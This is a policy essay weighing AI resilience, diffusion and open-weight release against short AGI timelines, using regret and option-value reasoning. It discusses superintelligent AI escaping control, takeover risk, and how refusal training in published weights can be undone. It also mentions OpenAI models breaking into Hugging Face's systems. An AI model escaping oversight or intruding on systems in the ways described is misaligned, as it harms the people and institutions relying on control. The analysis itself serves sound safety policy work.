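# How AI resilience and adoption policies fare if transformative AI arrives within a few years

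## What resilience-first policy claims, and what it concedes

In AI policy, resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm. Governments have to build this capacity before the harm occurs. Those that put resilience first concentrate on sturdier infrastructure, early warning, incident reporting and technical expertise within the state, and put much less effort into controlling who may build or obtain powerful AI. Supporters usually also want diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use by firms, governments and people. They argue that defenders need the tools as much as attackers do, and that AI brings economic benefits only if it is used.

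The best-known case for this programme is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that AI could bring enormous change, but not suddenly, because a new capability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and then firms and laws have to reorganise around it. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories.

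In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the thesis to the causal claim that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. If that is right, policymakers can intervene at many points between development and harm, and they can worry less about how fast development moves. Narayanan and Kapoor say most of the resulting agenda will help however AI develops. The hard test of that claim is a future they think unlikely, in which AI able to do nearly all human cognitive work arrives within a few years.

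### Resilience among four ways of governing technology

Narayanan and Kapoor take the concept from Marchant and Stevens, two legal scholars at Arizona State University. *Resilience* (Marchant and Stevens, 2017) describes four approaches to governing emerging technologies such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology, gene editing and AI. Risk analysis means estimating a technology's dangers and reducing them to an acceptable level. Precaution means restricting a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Liability means making those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. Under the resilience approach, policymakers accept that some harm will occur and prepare society to absorb it.

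Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can foresee a new technology's risks well enough to act on them in advance (ex ante). Even for furans and dioxins, which are toxic chemicals, analysts using the same experimental evidence have produced risk estimates that differ 1,600-fold, depending on their assumptions. Precaution avoids some of these calculations, but it usually ignores what society loses by going without the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor note that liability has weaknesses too, because it is often unclear who caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits can deter useful development.

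Marchant and Stevens list fairly concrete resilience tools. Some are procedures for noticing harm early and responding fast, such as periodic review of rules, monitoring of products after sale, and emergency powers. Others limit the damage directly: stockpiles, redundant systems, back-up regulation, product recalls, and kill switches.

According to an ASU College of Law summary of Marchant and Stevens's article, resilience measures cannot and should not entirely replace risk analysis and precaution. The article itself makes a parenthetical exception for likely risks that are serious and irreversible, where the case for precautionary rules in advance is "much stronger". Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, recommend resilience as the overarching approach to *catastrophic* risks, a category close to the one Marchant and Stevens except.

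They answer that catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent) is a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. For bioterrorism, they expect defences such as controls on dangerous materials to work whether or not the attacker used AI. This answer is reasonable, but the part about misalignment depends on a view of AI that people who expect a fast transition reject.

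Narayanan and Kapoor also broaden the concept of resilience. Marchant and Stevens class it as a response to harm that has already happened, though they note that it often needs planning. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on preparation, and they want resilience to reduce the chance that a shock leads to harm at all. Their examples of shocks include a sudden jump in what attackers can do, the theft of a company's model, and the release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to copy, run and modify. The last example is awkward because the same essay recommends open release as a way to build resilience.

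### Four categories, one of them with a warning

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the many proposals for AI resilience into four categories. They call only the first three "no regret", meaning that these policies will help however AI develops. They don't make the stronger claim that the policies would also be the best use of scarce time in every future.

| Category | Examples | When the authors expect it to help |
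|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | Protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and equitable labour markets | Whatever AI becomes |
| Prerequisites for defence and policymaking | Funding for research on AI risks, transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, AI literacy | Whatever AI becomes |
| Warning and defence | Early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, reporting of adverse events, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Whatever AI becomes |
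| Openness and decentralisation | Competition, including through open model releases; wide availability of AI for defence; several regulators in place of one | If AI is a normal technology |

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the last row that these measures might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI. If the main danger is people using AI for terrorism, cyberwar, undermining democracy or commercial exploitation, society is safer when no single actor holds most of the power and tools. But if the main danger is a superintelligent system that escapes control, a handful of closely watched developers looks safer than thousands of unwatched copies. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable" and do not expect compromise to work. They say that fostering open-source AI will help to govern normal technology but risks unleashing an out-of-control superintelligence.

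They still recommend the openness measures, but say policymakers should pursue them "cautiously" and "for now", and should be better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changes.

The essay's support for open release is in tension with another of its principles. Because experts will not agree about AI risk, it argues, policymakers should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Open release fails that test by the essay's own description. The essay's best defence is that the alternative fails too. It argues that nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, would concentrate the market and leave society brittle when a model leaks. Since neither choice is safe, the essay bases its recommendation on the future it considers the median one. This is coherent, but it makes the recommendation depend on a forecast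 and on the ability to reverse course. The essay itself notes that nobody can control the further spread of an open-weight model.

People can want more resilience without sharing the normal-technology view. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a regular feature of economic life. He argues that the benefit left after accidents is what counts for a country, so one that loses the race to advanced AI but handles incidents better could still come out ahead. However, his scenarios lie between radical abundance and cataclysm, and his argument depends on costs and benefits accumulating over years. It lends less support to resilience if the decisive events happen within a few months.

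### What the other camp accepts

*AI 2027*, a scenario also published in April 2025, is the most prominent forecast opposed to the normal-technology view. In it, AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the scenario, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing a statement of what they agree on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

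The joint essay defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), a term that people in this debate use loosely, as something like "humans in the cloud". These are AI systems that learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, act on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans do. They can do virtually all human cognitive work just as well, but faster and more cheaply. Until such systems exist, both camps expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology.

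On policy they agree about quite a lot:

- Governments and companies should invest in alignment research, and nobody should rely on alignment as the last or only line of defence. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
- Developers of frontier AI should disclose their safety measures and submit to regular independent audits, with stronger protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside researchers.
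- Governments need the technical expertise to track both what AI can do and how far it has spread.
- Diffusion through the economy is generally good, though the authors are not recommending "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".
- Rapid capability gains achieved in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for them.

This list overlaps heavily with the prerequisites and the warning-and-defence measures in the table, which is evidence that those policies are robust, because people who expect superintelligence want them too. The list does not include open-weight release, competition between developers or multiple regulators. People who agree that a policy helps may also disagree about whether it will be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls outside the AI system will help to manage the effects of deployment even where alignment is imperfect. AI 2027 accepts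 this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most important concession, made in the Asterisk essay, is that their framework will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if strong AGI arrives and enters use within ten years. They consider that unlikely because they think strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory alone. It would need a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. If it arrived gradually in this way, their framework might remain useful. Their guide to the normal-technology thesis says that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong, and that this becomes more probable if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.

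### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

In this debate, "short timelines" means the expectation that strong AGI, or the full automation of AI research, will arrive within roughly two to five years. A year ago, even the AI 2027 team's forecasts were near the far end of that range or beyond it. Their median dates for strong AGI in the joint essay were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland), and both camps agreed that it would probably not arrive before 2029.

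The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which it defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An update in August gives a simple version of the calculation, which subtracts one from the factor by which AI currently speeds up software engineers and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder at 20. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, ending in the spring of 2028. The doubling time is the least reliable input, because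 it draws partly on surveys in which employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated their own speed-up, and the forecasters suspect that they overestimated it.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR found the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

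This considerably shortened the timelines of people who already expected transformative AI soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. The more bullish of them no longer hold the view about 2029 agreed in the joint essay. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

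There are good reasons to discount all this somewhat. The AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that sceptics complain about a lack of rigour and suggest that fast-growing spending on computing power explains the progress. Rodriguez says METR ruled that explanation out, but outsiders can't check. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the updates go in the right direction but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when events take longer.

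Narayanan, the leading advocate of resilience, has not changed his mind either. Commenting on a chart of how much of its research Anthropic delegates to AI, he argued that delegating tasks is far from automating a whole process, and that people will remain the bottleneck in the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. But he also wrote that human control could break down under "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement in a closed loop), and that regulators would do better to target that loop than to set thresholds for computing power. He therefore now considers a development inside the laboratory worth regulating, although the original thesis placed risk mainly at deployment.

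The two camps disagree much more about the long run. In the Asterisk essay, written a year before METR's report, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expect people to do better than the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The gap between 2027 and a date beyond 2075 is partly due to the dates referring to different events, since a company could automate its own AI research well before AI surpassed people in every other job.

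## How to test whether a policy is no-regret

When forecasts differ by decades, policymakers look for measures they won't regret whichever forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor say that three of their four categories of resilience policy meet this standard. But people use "no regret" to make at least three different claims, and they often treat support for the easiest one as support for all of them.

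### Harmless, unbeaten or sufficient

In the modest sense, a no-regret policy does some good, or at least no damage, in every plausible future. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor mean. For example, if developers have to report serious AI incidents, regulators learn something useful whether AI spreads slowly over decades or transforms the economy by 2028.

A much bolder claim is that a policy is unbeaten, meaning that no available alternative would have done better in any future. This is what the words imply if one takes them literally. Regret, in decision theory, is the gap between what a policy yields in a given future and what the best available policy would have yielded there, so a policy has no regret only if that gap is zero everywhere. Few policies are that good. An incident-reporting system needs officials with technical expertise, and governments don't have many of them. If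 strong AGI were eighteen months away, those officials might do more good by helping developers protect their models from theft. The reporting system would still be harmless, but the government would regret having chosen it. (This matters only when policies compete for the same people, money or legislative time. A government that can afford both should have both.)

No-regret policies may not be sufficient, though it is easy to assume they are without saying so. In his March 2025 essay *What if the timelines are correct?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed four policies he had been advocating: outside organisations that can measure and evaluate AI systems, better government monitoring of the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and stronger security at frontier developers. He called these minimal "no regret" actions because they would be useful whether powerful AI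 arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But he wrote that they would "almost certainly not" be enough if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

He named three further steps that short timelines might justify, and he expected people to regret all of them if timelines turned out long. Developers could tighten security until spies and disloyal employees had little chance of succeeding, but this would make work there unpleasant, slow progress, and perhaps lead companies to abandon strict security after a few years. Governments could require outside testing before release, but this would add friction and might provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Worried people could publicly demonstrate specific misuses. A demonstration might convince policymakers, but it might also give someone the idea of trying it, and if the misuse never came, people would be less likely to believe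 the next warning.

Some of Clark's classifications are debatable. More chips and electricity also speed up AI development, so someone who fears a fast transition might not consider them harmless. The joint essay in Asterisk also shows both camps supporting regular independent audits of frontier developers, which is close to the testing that Clark expected to regret. But his main point still holds. A list of policies that are harmless in every future leaves out anything that is badly needed in one future and harmful in another.

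### A worked example

Suppose a developer has trained a capable model and can either release its weights now or wait a year. The payoffs below are illustrative and are given in arbitrary units of benefit to society.

| | Long timelines | Short timelines | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +3 | −10 | 10 |
| Wait a year | +2 | 0 | 1 |

If timelines are long, releasing the model's weights brings research and competition worth 3 units, and delaying release by a year reduces that to 2. If timelines are short, the released model helps attackers or escapes human control, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that waits learns within the year whether timelines are short and, if they are, does not release the weights.

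One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. No-regret policy is attractive because policymakers who find a policy that dominates all the others can ignore forecasts. No policy does so here, because release does better than waiting on long timelines and worse on short ones. Waiting is harmless, since its payoff never falls below zero, but it doesn't dominate release.

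*Minimax regret* is a rule for choosing a policy when nobody knows the probabilities of different futures. A policy's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best alternative, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Releasing now could fall short by 10 and waiting by only 1, so under this rule the developer should wait.

An option's *expected value* is the sum of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If p is the probability of short timelines, the expected value is 3(1 − p) − 10p for releasing now and 2(1 − p) for waiting. Releasing now has the higher expected value only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

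With two policies and two futures, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as expected value does when both futures are equally likely. So someone who uses minimax regret because they distrust probabilities ends up acting as if p were 50%.

So far the example assumes that holding back the weights keeps the capability out of circulation. That may be false, because another developer could release an equivalent model anyway. Let q be the chance of this on short timelines. Waiting then yields −10q in that future, not 0, and release adds only 10(1 − q) to the expected damage. The break-even probability becomes

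1 / (1 + 10(1 − q)).

The break-even probability of short timelines is 9% when q is zero, 17% when q is 0.5, and 50% when q is 0.9. On these payoffs, someone who gives short timelines a 5% probability should release whatever q is. Someone who gives them 40% should wait if q is 0.5 but release if q is 0.9. For the second person, finding out how closely open-weight developers follow the frontier is at least as useful as getting a better estimate of when strong AGI will arrive.

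The formula leaves out the months that defenders might gain from waiting even when an equivalent model does appear. Also, q partly depends on what everyone else decides. If each developer releases because it expects the others to, that shared expectation makes q high. A government can lower q by setting a rule for every developer within its reach, which no single company can do.

Suppose instead that a slow defence, such as a programme to harden hospital computer systems, costs 1, takes four years, and would bring benefits of 3 on long timelines. On short timelines it would arrive too late, but the only loss would be the money spent. Judged by expected value, the programme is worth starting as long as p is below two-thirds, a much higher threshold than 9%.

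That calculation changes if the programme displaces something urgent. Suppose the same engineers could have spent this year on emergency measures worth 4 on short timelines and nothing on long ones. The programme's regret on short timelines is then 5, and the break-even probability falls to 2/7, or about 29%. The loss from a late defence is therefore at most its cost plus the value of whatever it displaced. This limit makes it a *low-regret* policy, one whose loss is small and bounded in the futures where it proves unnecessary or late, although whether the loss is small depends on what else the engineers could have been doing.

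### What a year of waiting is worth

Waiting does well in the example mostly because the developer learns something in the meantime. *Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists first developed the theory for decisions about forests and wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving an area and developing it irreversibly. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, a result known as the irreversibility effect.

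Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the argument out in two periods. A planner decides now whether to develop the land. If the planner develops it, there is no second decision to make. If not, the planner finds out at the start of the next period how much each use is worth, and then picks the better one. Let H be the later value of holding back and G the later value of going ahead, both uncertain today. Option value is then

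E[max(H, G)] − max(E[H], E[G]),

where E stands for the average over possible futures. The left-hand term is the average result for a planner who learns first and then chooses. The right-hand term is the best average result for a planner who has to choose blind. A planner who learns can always ignore the information, so the difference is never negative.

The release example works the same way. Suppose p is 10% and never releasing the model is worth 0. A developer that waits a year and learns which future it is in before deciding gets 2 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, an average of 1.8. A developer that waits a year, learns nothing, and releases anyway gets 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. The option value is the difference, 1.0. Releasing today yields 1.7, which is better than waiting without learning but worse than waiting and learning. On these numbers, a developer that left learning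 out of the calculation would make the mistake of releasing today.

The case for waiting is narrow, though, and depends on the year producing clear evidence. Suppose the developer has a chance s of noticing in time if timelines are short, and assume there are no false alarms. Waiting beats immediate release only if s is greater than (1 − p)/(10p). The developer has to catch more than 90% of short-timeline cases if p is 10%, but only more than 40% if p is 20%. So the less likely short timelines seem, the more reliable the warning signs have to be to justify waiting.

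METR's investigation inside Anthropic is a modestly encouraging sign that a year could teach that much. It led several forecasters to change their dates in under three months, and nobody had to release anything for it to happen. But it did not settle the matter for sceptics.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed what he calls independent learning, where information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. With AI, some information comes only from use. Narayanan and Kapoor list research on AI risks among the reasons to favour open-weight models. To the extent that they are right, policymakers learn less by waiting than the standard model implies and might prefer a small, reversible deployment to none.

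The irreversibility effect also doesn't mean that one should always wait. Under the stopping rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), an investor should make an irreversible investment once delay would cost more than the expected new information is worth. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses climate change to show a complication. Money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, which is a reason to wait for better science, but the warming that happens in the meantime may be irreversible too. Similarly, a government that delays an irreversible AI release keeps its options open, while one that delays building a defence may lose the chance to have it in time. Option value supports caution about irreversible steps, not the general inaction that people sometimes use it to justify.

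"Irreversible" is also hard to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that time runs in one direction, so any loss is irreversible in some sense. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* takes a more practical approach and treats reversibility as a matter of degree. An action is more reversible the more its effects would fade if people stopped sustaining it, and the more people could undo the rest if they tried. By this test, publishing a model's weights is close to fully irreversible. A subsidy for adopting AI is in the middle, since the government can stop paying but organisations will already have reorganised.

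Economists also disagree about how widely the effect holds. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) says the founding papers established it for all-or-nothing choices and for linear benefits. Later work suggested that it often fails when people can choose how much to invest and benefits are not linear. Narain and her co-authors think those critics mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that real exceptions are rare. The result is fairly safe for publishing weights, which is nearly all-or-nothing, but less certain for how fast a civil service should adopt AI, which is a question of degree.

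The size of option value also varies a lot. The OECD chapter mentions research on Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75% of what people were willing to pay. The Costa Rican result seems the more important warning for AI policy. If the −10 in the example should be −1 or −100, a careful estimate of option value won't make up for that error.

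### Whether to use probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject much of this calculation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that a probability must be based on a record of similar cases, as when an insurer estimates the risk of car accidents, or on an exact model, as in poker. Forecasters have neither for AI catastrophe, so they report personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can reliably quantify what society loses by restricting AI either. Even the direction of some effects is in dispute, since Narayanan and Kapoor think restriction could make catastrophe more likely.

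They also object on political grounds to licensing AI development, because it restricts people's freedom in a way that funding defences does not. They think a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they don't see how a cost-benefit analysis could quantify the harm of breaking that principle. They therefore want policies to be acceptable to people with very different values, as well as robust (at least harmless if the assumptions behind them fail).

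Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because they think further evidence could resolve the uncertainty about it. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or not, and further measurement could show which. By contrast, when an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the number mostly reflects events that have yet to unfold, and more observation is unlikely to settle the question.

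*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, takes the passage to imply that policymakers should give speculative risks low priority, though it acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend this. It argues that the distinction doesn't hold up, because someone with perfect foreknowledge would put nuclear war at 0% or 100% too, and forecasters disagree widely about that risk. The middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The reply concedes that AI is harder to forecast, but only as a matter of degree. It also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of inconsistency, because they want governments to worry that AI might erode social trust, even though nobody has a precise model of how that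 would happen.

The AI Futures writers also object that the distinction would lead to bad decisions even if it were sound. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic. Others pointed out that this required unproven assumptions, and that the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The second group's method was respectable, but their conclusion was wrong. The AI Futures writers admit that plenty of scares come to nothing, but they object to treating great uncertainty about a danger as confidence that the danger is absent.

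AI Futures has the stronger argument on the narrow question of priority because of option value. If research could resolve the risk of misalignment, it is better to learn before acting. Someone who accepts the asteroid comparison therefore has a reason to delay irreversible steps until the research is done, if it can be done in time. Astronomers who saw a 2% chance of impact rightly kept measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on misalignment.

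The objection to made-up numbers is harder to dismiss, but a break-even calculation needs less from forecasters than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. Forecasters only need to judge whether p is above or below the threshold, and people whose estimates differ by a factor of two will often agree on that. The payoffs are the weak point, because changing the −10 to −100, with q at zero, lowers the threshold from 9% to about 1%. The calculation is best used to show which assumption a policy depends on, and it would be a mistake to treat the result as a measurement.

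None of this answers Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection. No formula can settle whether a 40% chance of disaster justifies restricting what people can build. AI Futures replies that preventing AI from entrenching discrimination, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, also limits freedom based on contested beliefs. That is a fair point, but it shows only that both sides have to justify their restrictions.

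The robustness criterion would rule out all three of the steps that Clark, in his essay, thought short timelines might require, because each does harm if timelines are long. A government that adopts only robust policies is therefore also betting that short timelines won't happen, or that those policies will be enough if they do.

### From no regret to low regret

A looser standard would let some of those steps back in. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank usually called IFP, proposed one in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research. IFP was unsure how much such research would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It thought some preparation was justified anyway, and suggested that any near-term policy should meet five criteria:

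- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

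The main requirement of a low-regret policy is that it cost little if the danger never comes. For example, IFP proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for evaluating AI, at least $84 million a year. If AI never automates its own research, the government will have spent a modest sum on expertise that is useful for other AI risks. The remaining criteria deal with side effects that a simple payoff table leaves out, such as those of a rule that only careful companies obey.

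IFP also usefully counts the regret that can follow from doing nothing, since inaction isn't necessarily safe. If the dangers became obvious and no plan existed, politicians under pressure might adopt a crude policy, such as IFP's example of a ban on new data centres.

A measure could meet all five criteria and still be insufficient or arrive too late, for instance in 2031. IFP calls its budget figure a minimum and says that managing a real response to automated AI research would probably take much more. It also warns that acceleration could come quickly and with little notice, yet several of its 23 recommendations depend on new legislation, research programmes or electricity supply.

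### How much weight short timelines deserve

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research group describes as a rough note, disputes the view that policymakers should plan mainly for the short case because the danger is greatest and preparation is thinnest there. The weight a scenario deserves depends on its probability multiplied by leverage, meaning how much one's actions can be expected to improve things if that scenario occurs. Even a likely and terrible scenario deserves little effort if nothing one does would change it.

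Forethought compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Shorter timelines bring a higher risk of AI takeover, and fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, but there is also less time to recruit people, spend money well or work out what to do. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. Two contributors separately estimated how good that future would be, and both rated the 2035 case highest, at about 30% and 50% above 2027. With short timelines, they worried most about a few people seizing power during a very fast transition, and with long ones, about the growing influence of authoritarian governments, particularly China's.

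By these estimates, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start immediately may well manage this, so they should concentrate on short timelines. Funders should lean towards 2035, because turning money into useful projects takes time. People trying to improve the long-run future in ways other than preventing a takeover should probably plan for timelines of ten years or more.

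The estimates are rough, and the contributors say that making them on another day could have reversed the ranking of 2027 and 2035. Forethought wrote for people and funders who work on AI safety, not for governments. It deliberately left out how likely each case is, so anyone whose timelines have shortened since January should still give the short case somewhat more weight.

But the distinction between probability and leverage also applies to governments. In the release example, q measures lost leverage. When q is 0.9, withholding the weights changes the outcome in only one in ten short-timelines futures, however bad those futures are. A defence that takes four years to build has no leverage if transformative AI arrives in two. A ministry whose policy tools work slowly may reasonably leave part of the work on short timelines to agencies that can act within months, provided those agencies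 exist and someone has given them the job.

### Three questions for each policy

No single rule settles every case. Few policies dominate their alternatives, minimax regret involves an unstated assumption about probability, and expected value depends on accurate payoff estimates. Three questions cover most of what matters in these rules, and a policymaker can ask them of any measure, whether it builds resilience or restricts access.

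1. **Does it help?** A policymaker should ask this separately for long and short timelines, and compare the measure with what the same people and money could otherwise do. Where other actors can cancel the effect, as when someone else releases an equivalent model, only the remaining difference counts.
2. **Is it ready in time?** The relevant date is when the measure starts to reduce harm, which may be years after a parliament passes the law or approves the budget. Some measures give partial protection early, while others are useless until they are complete.
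3. **Can it be undone?** This covers how long reversal would take, who would resist it, and what would remain afterwards. It applies to restrictions and delays as well as to releases, because a missed opportunity to prepare can be as permanent as a published model.

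## Releasing model weights

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest step in the resilience agenda to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor still cautiously recommend it because it gives capable AI to defenders, researchers and smaller competitors. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, how well that recommendation holds up depends mostly on how much one more release adds to what people can already obtain.

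### After the weights are out

Model weights are files, so once a developer posts them, anyone can copy them, share them and run them on private machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the developer then permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, control access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Monitoring, filters and user bans all require control over access, so the main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. People who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

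Developers of closed models can change their release decisions more easily because they can suspend and restore access, which nobody can do with published weights. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its latest models, Fable and Mythos, on national security grounds, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model* (Nair, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, gave it to a small group of vetted partners, and scheduled a public launch after further government testing.

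A model can also become more dangerous after its release. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and then built GLM-5.3 on the same base model. The model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain to post-training, the additional training done after the main run. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai writes that the model's cyber capability grew faster than expected. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another well-equipped group could have tried something similar. A test before release therefore measures only what people can get a model to do at that date.

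Outsiders also keep discovering what published models can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. They did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The policy of permitting releases is much easier to reverse than a release. A government that allows developers to publish this year's models can refuse next year's, and a company can keep its next model closed. But a change of policy affects only later models, so it has to come before someone publishes a model that is too dangerous to have in circulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, expects smaller disasters from human misuse to come first and give people a chance to react, unless progress is too sudden. He also suspects that people won't react in earnest until something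 catastrophic happens or people are badly hurt. If AI improves faster, developers will have published more capable models by the time they do.

### What people gain from open weights

Releasing weights also has substantial benefits. AISI notes that organisations can host an open model privately, so that no data goes back to the developer, and can adapt it to their own tasks. No provider can alter or discontinue their copy. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team.

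Open models are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated network attacks cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. At the open models' prices, a hospital or a small software project could afford many more security checks, but attackers get the same savings.

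Defenders have already benefited from open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2 after guardrails prevented it from using US frontier models for the work. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws are of critical or high severity.

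Open weights also make fewer people dependent on a single supplier. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026) notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. The suspension showed why a government might value being able to withdraw a model, and why a business might not want to build on one that could suddenly be withdrawn. Competition between suppliers should also lower prices and spread control over the technology, though this may take several years.

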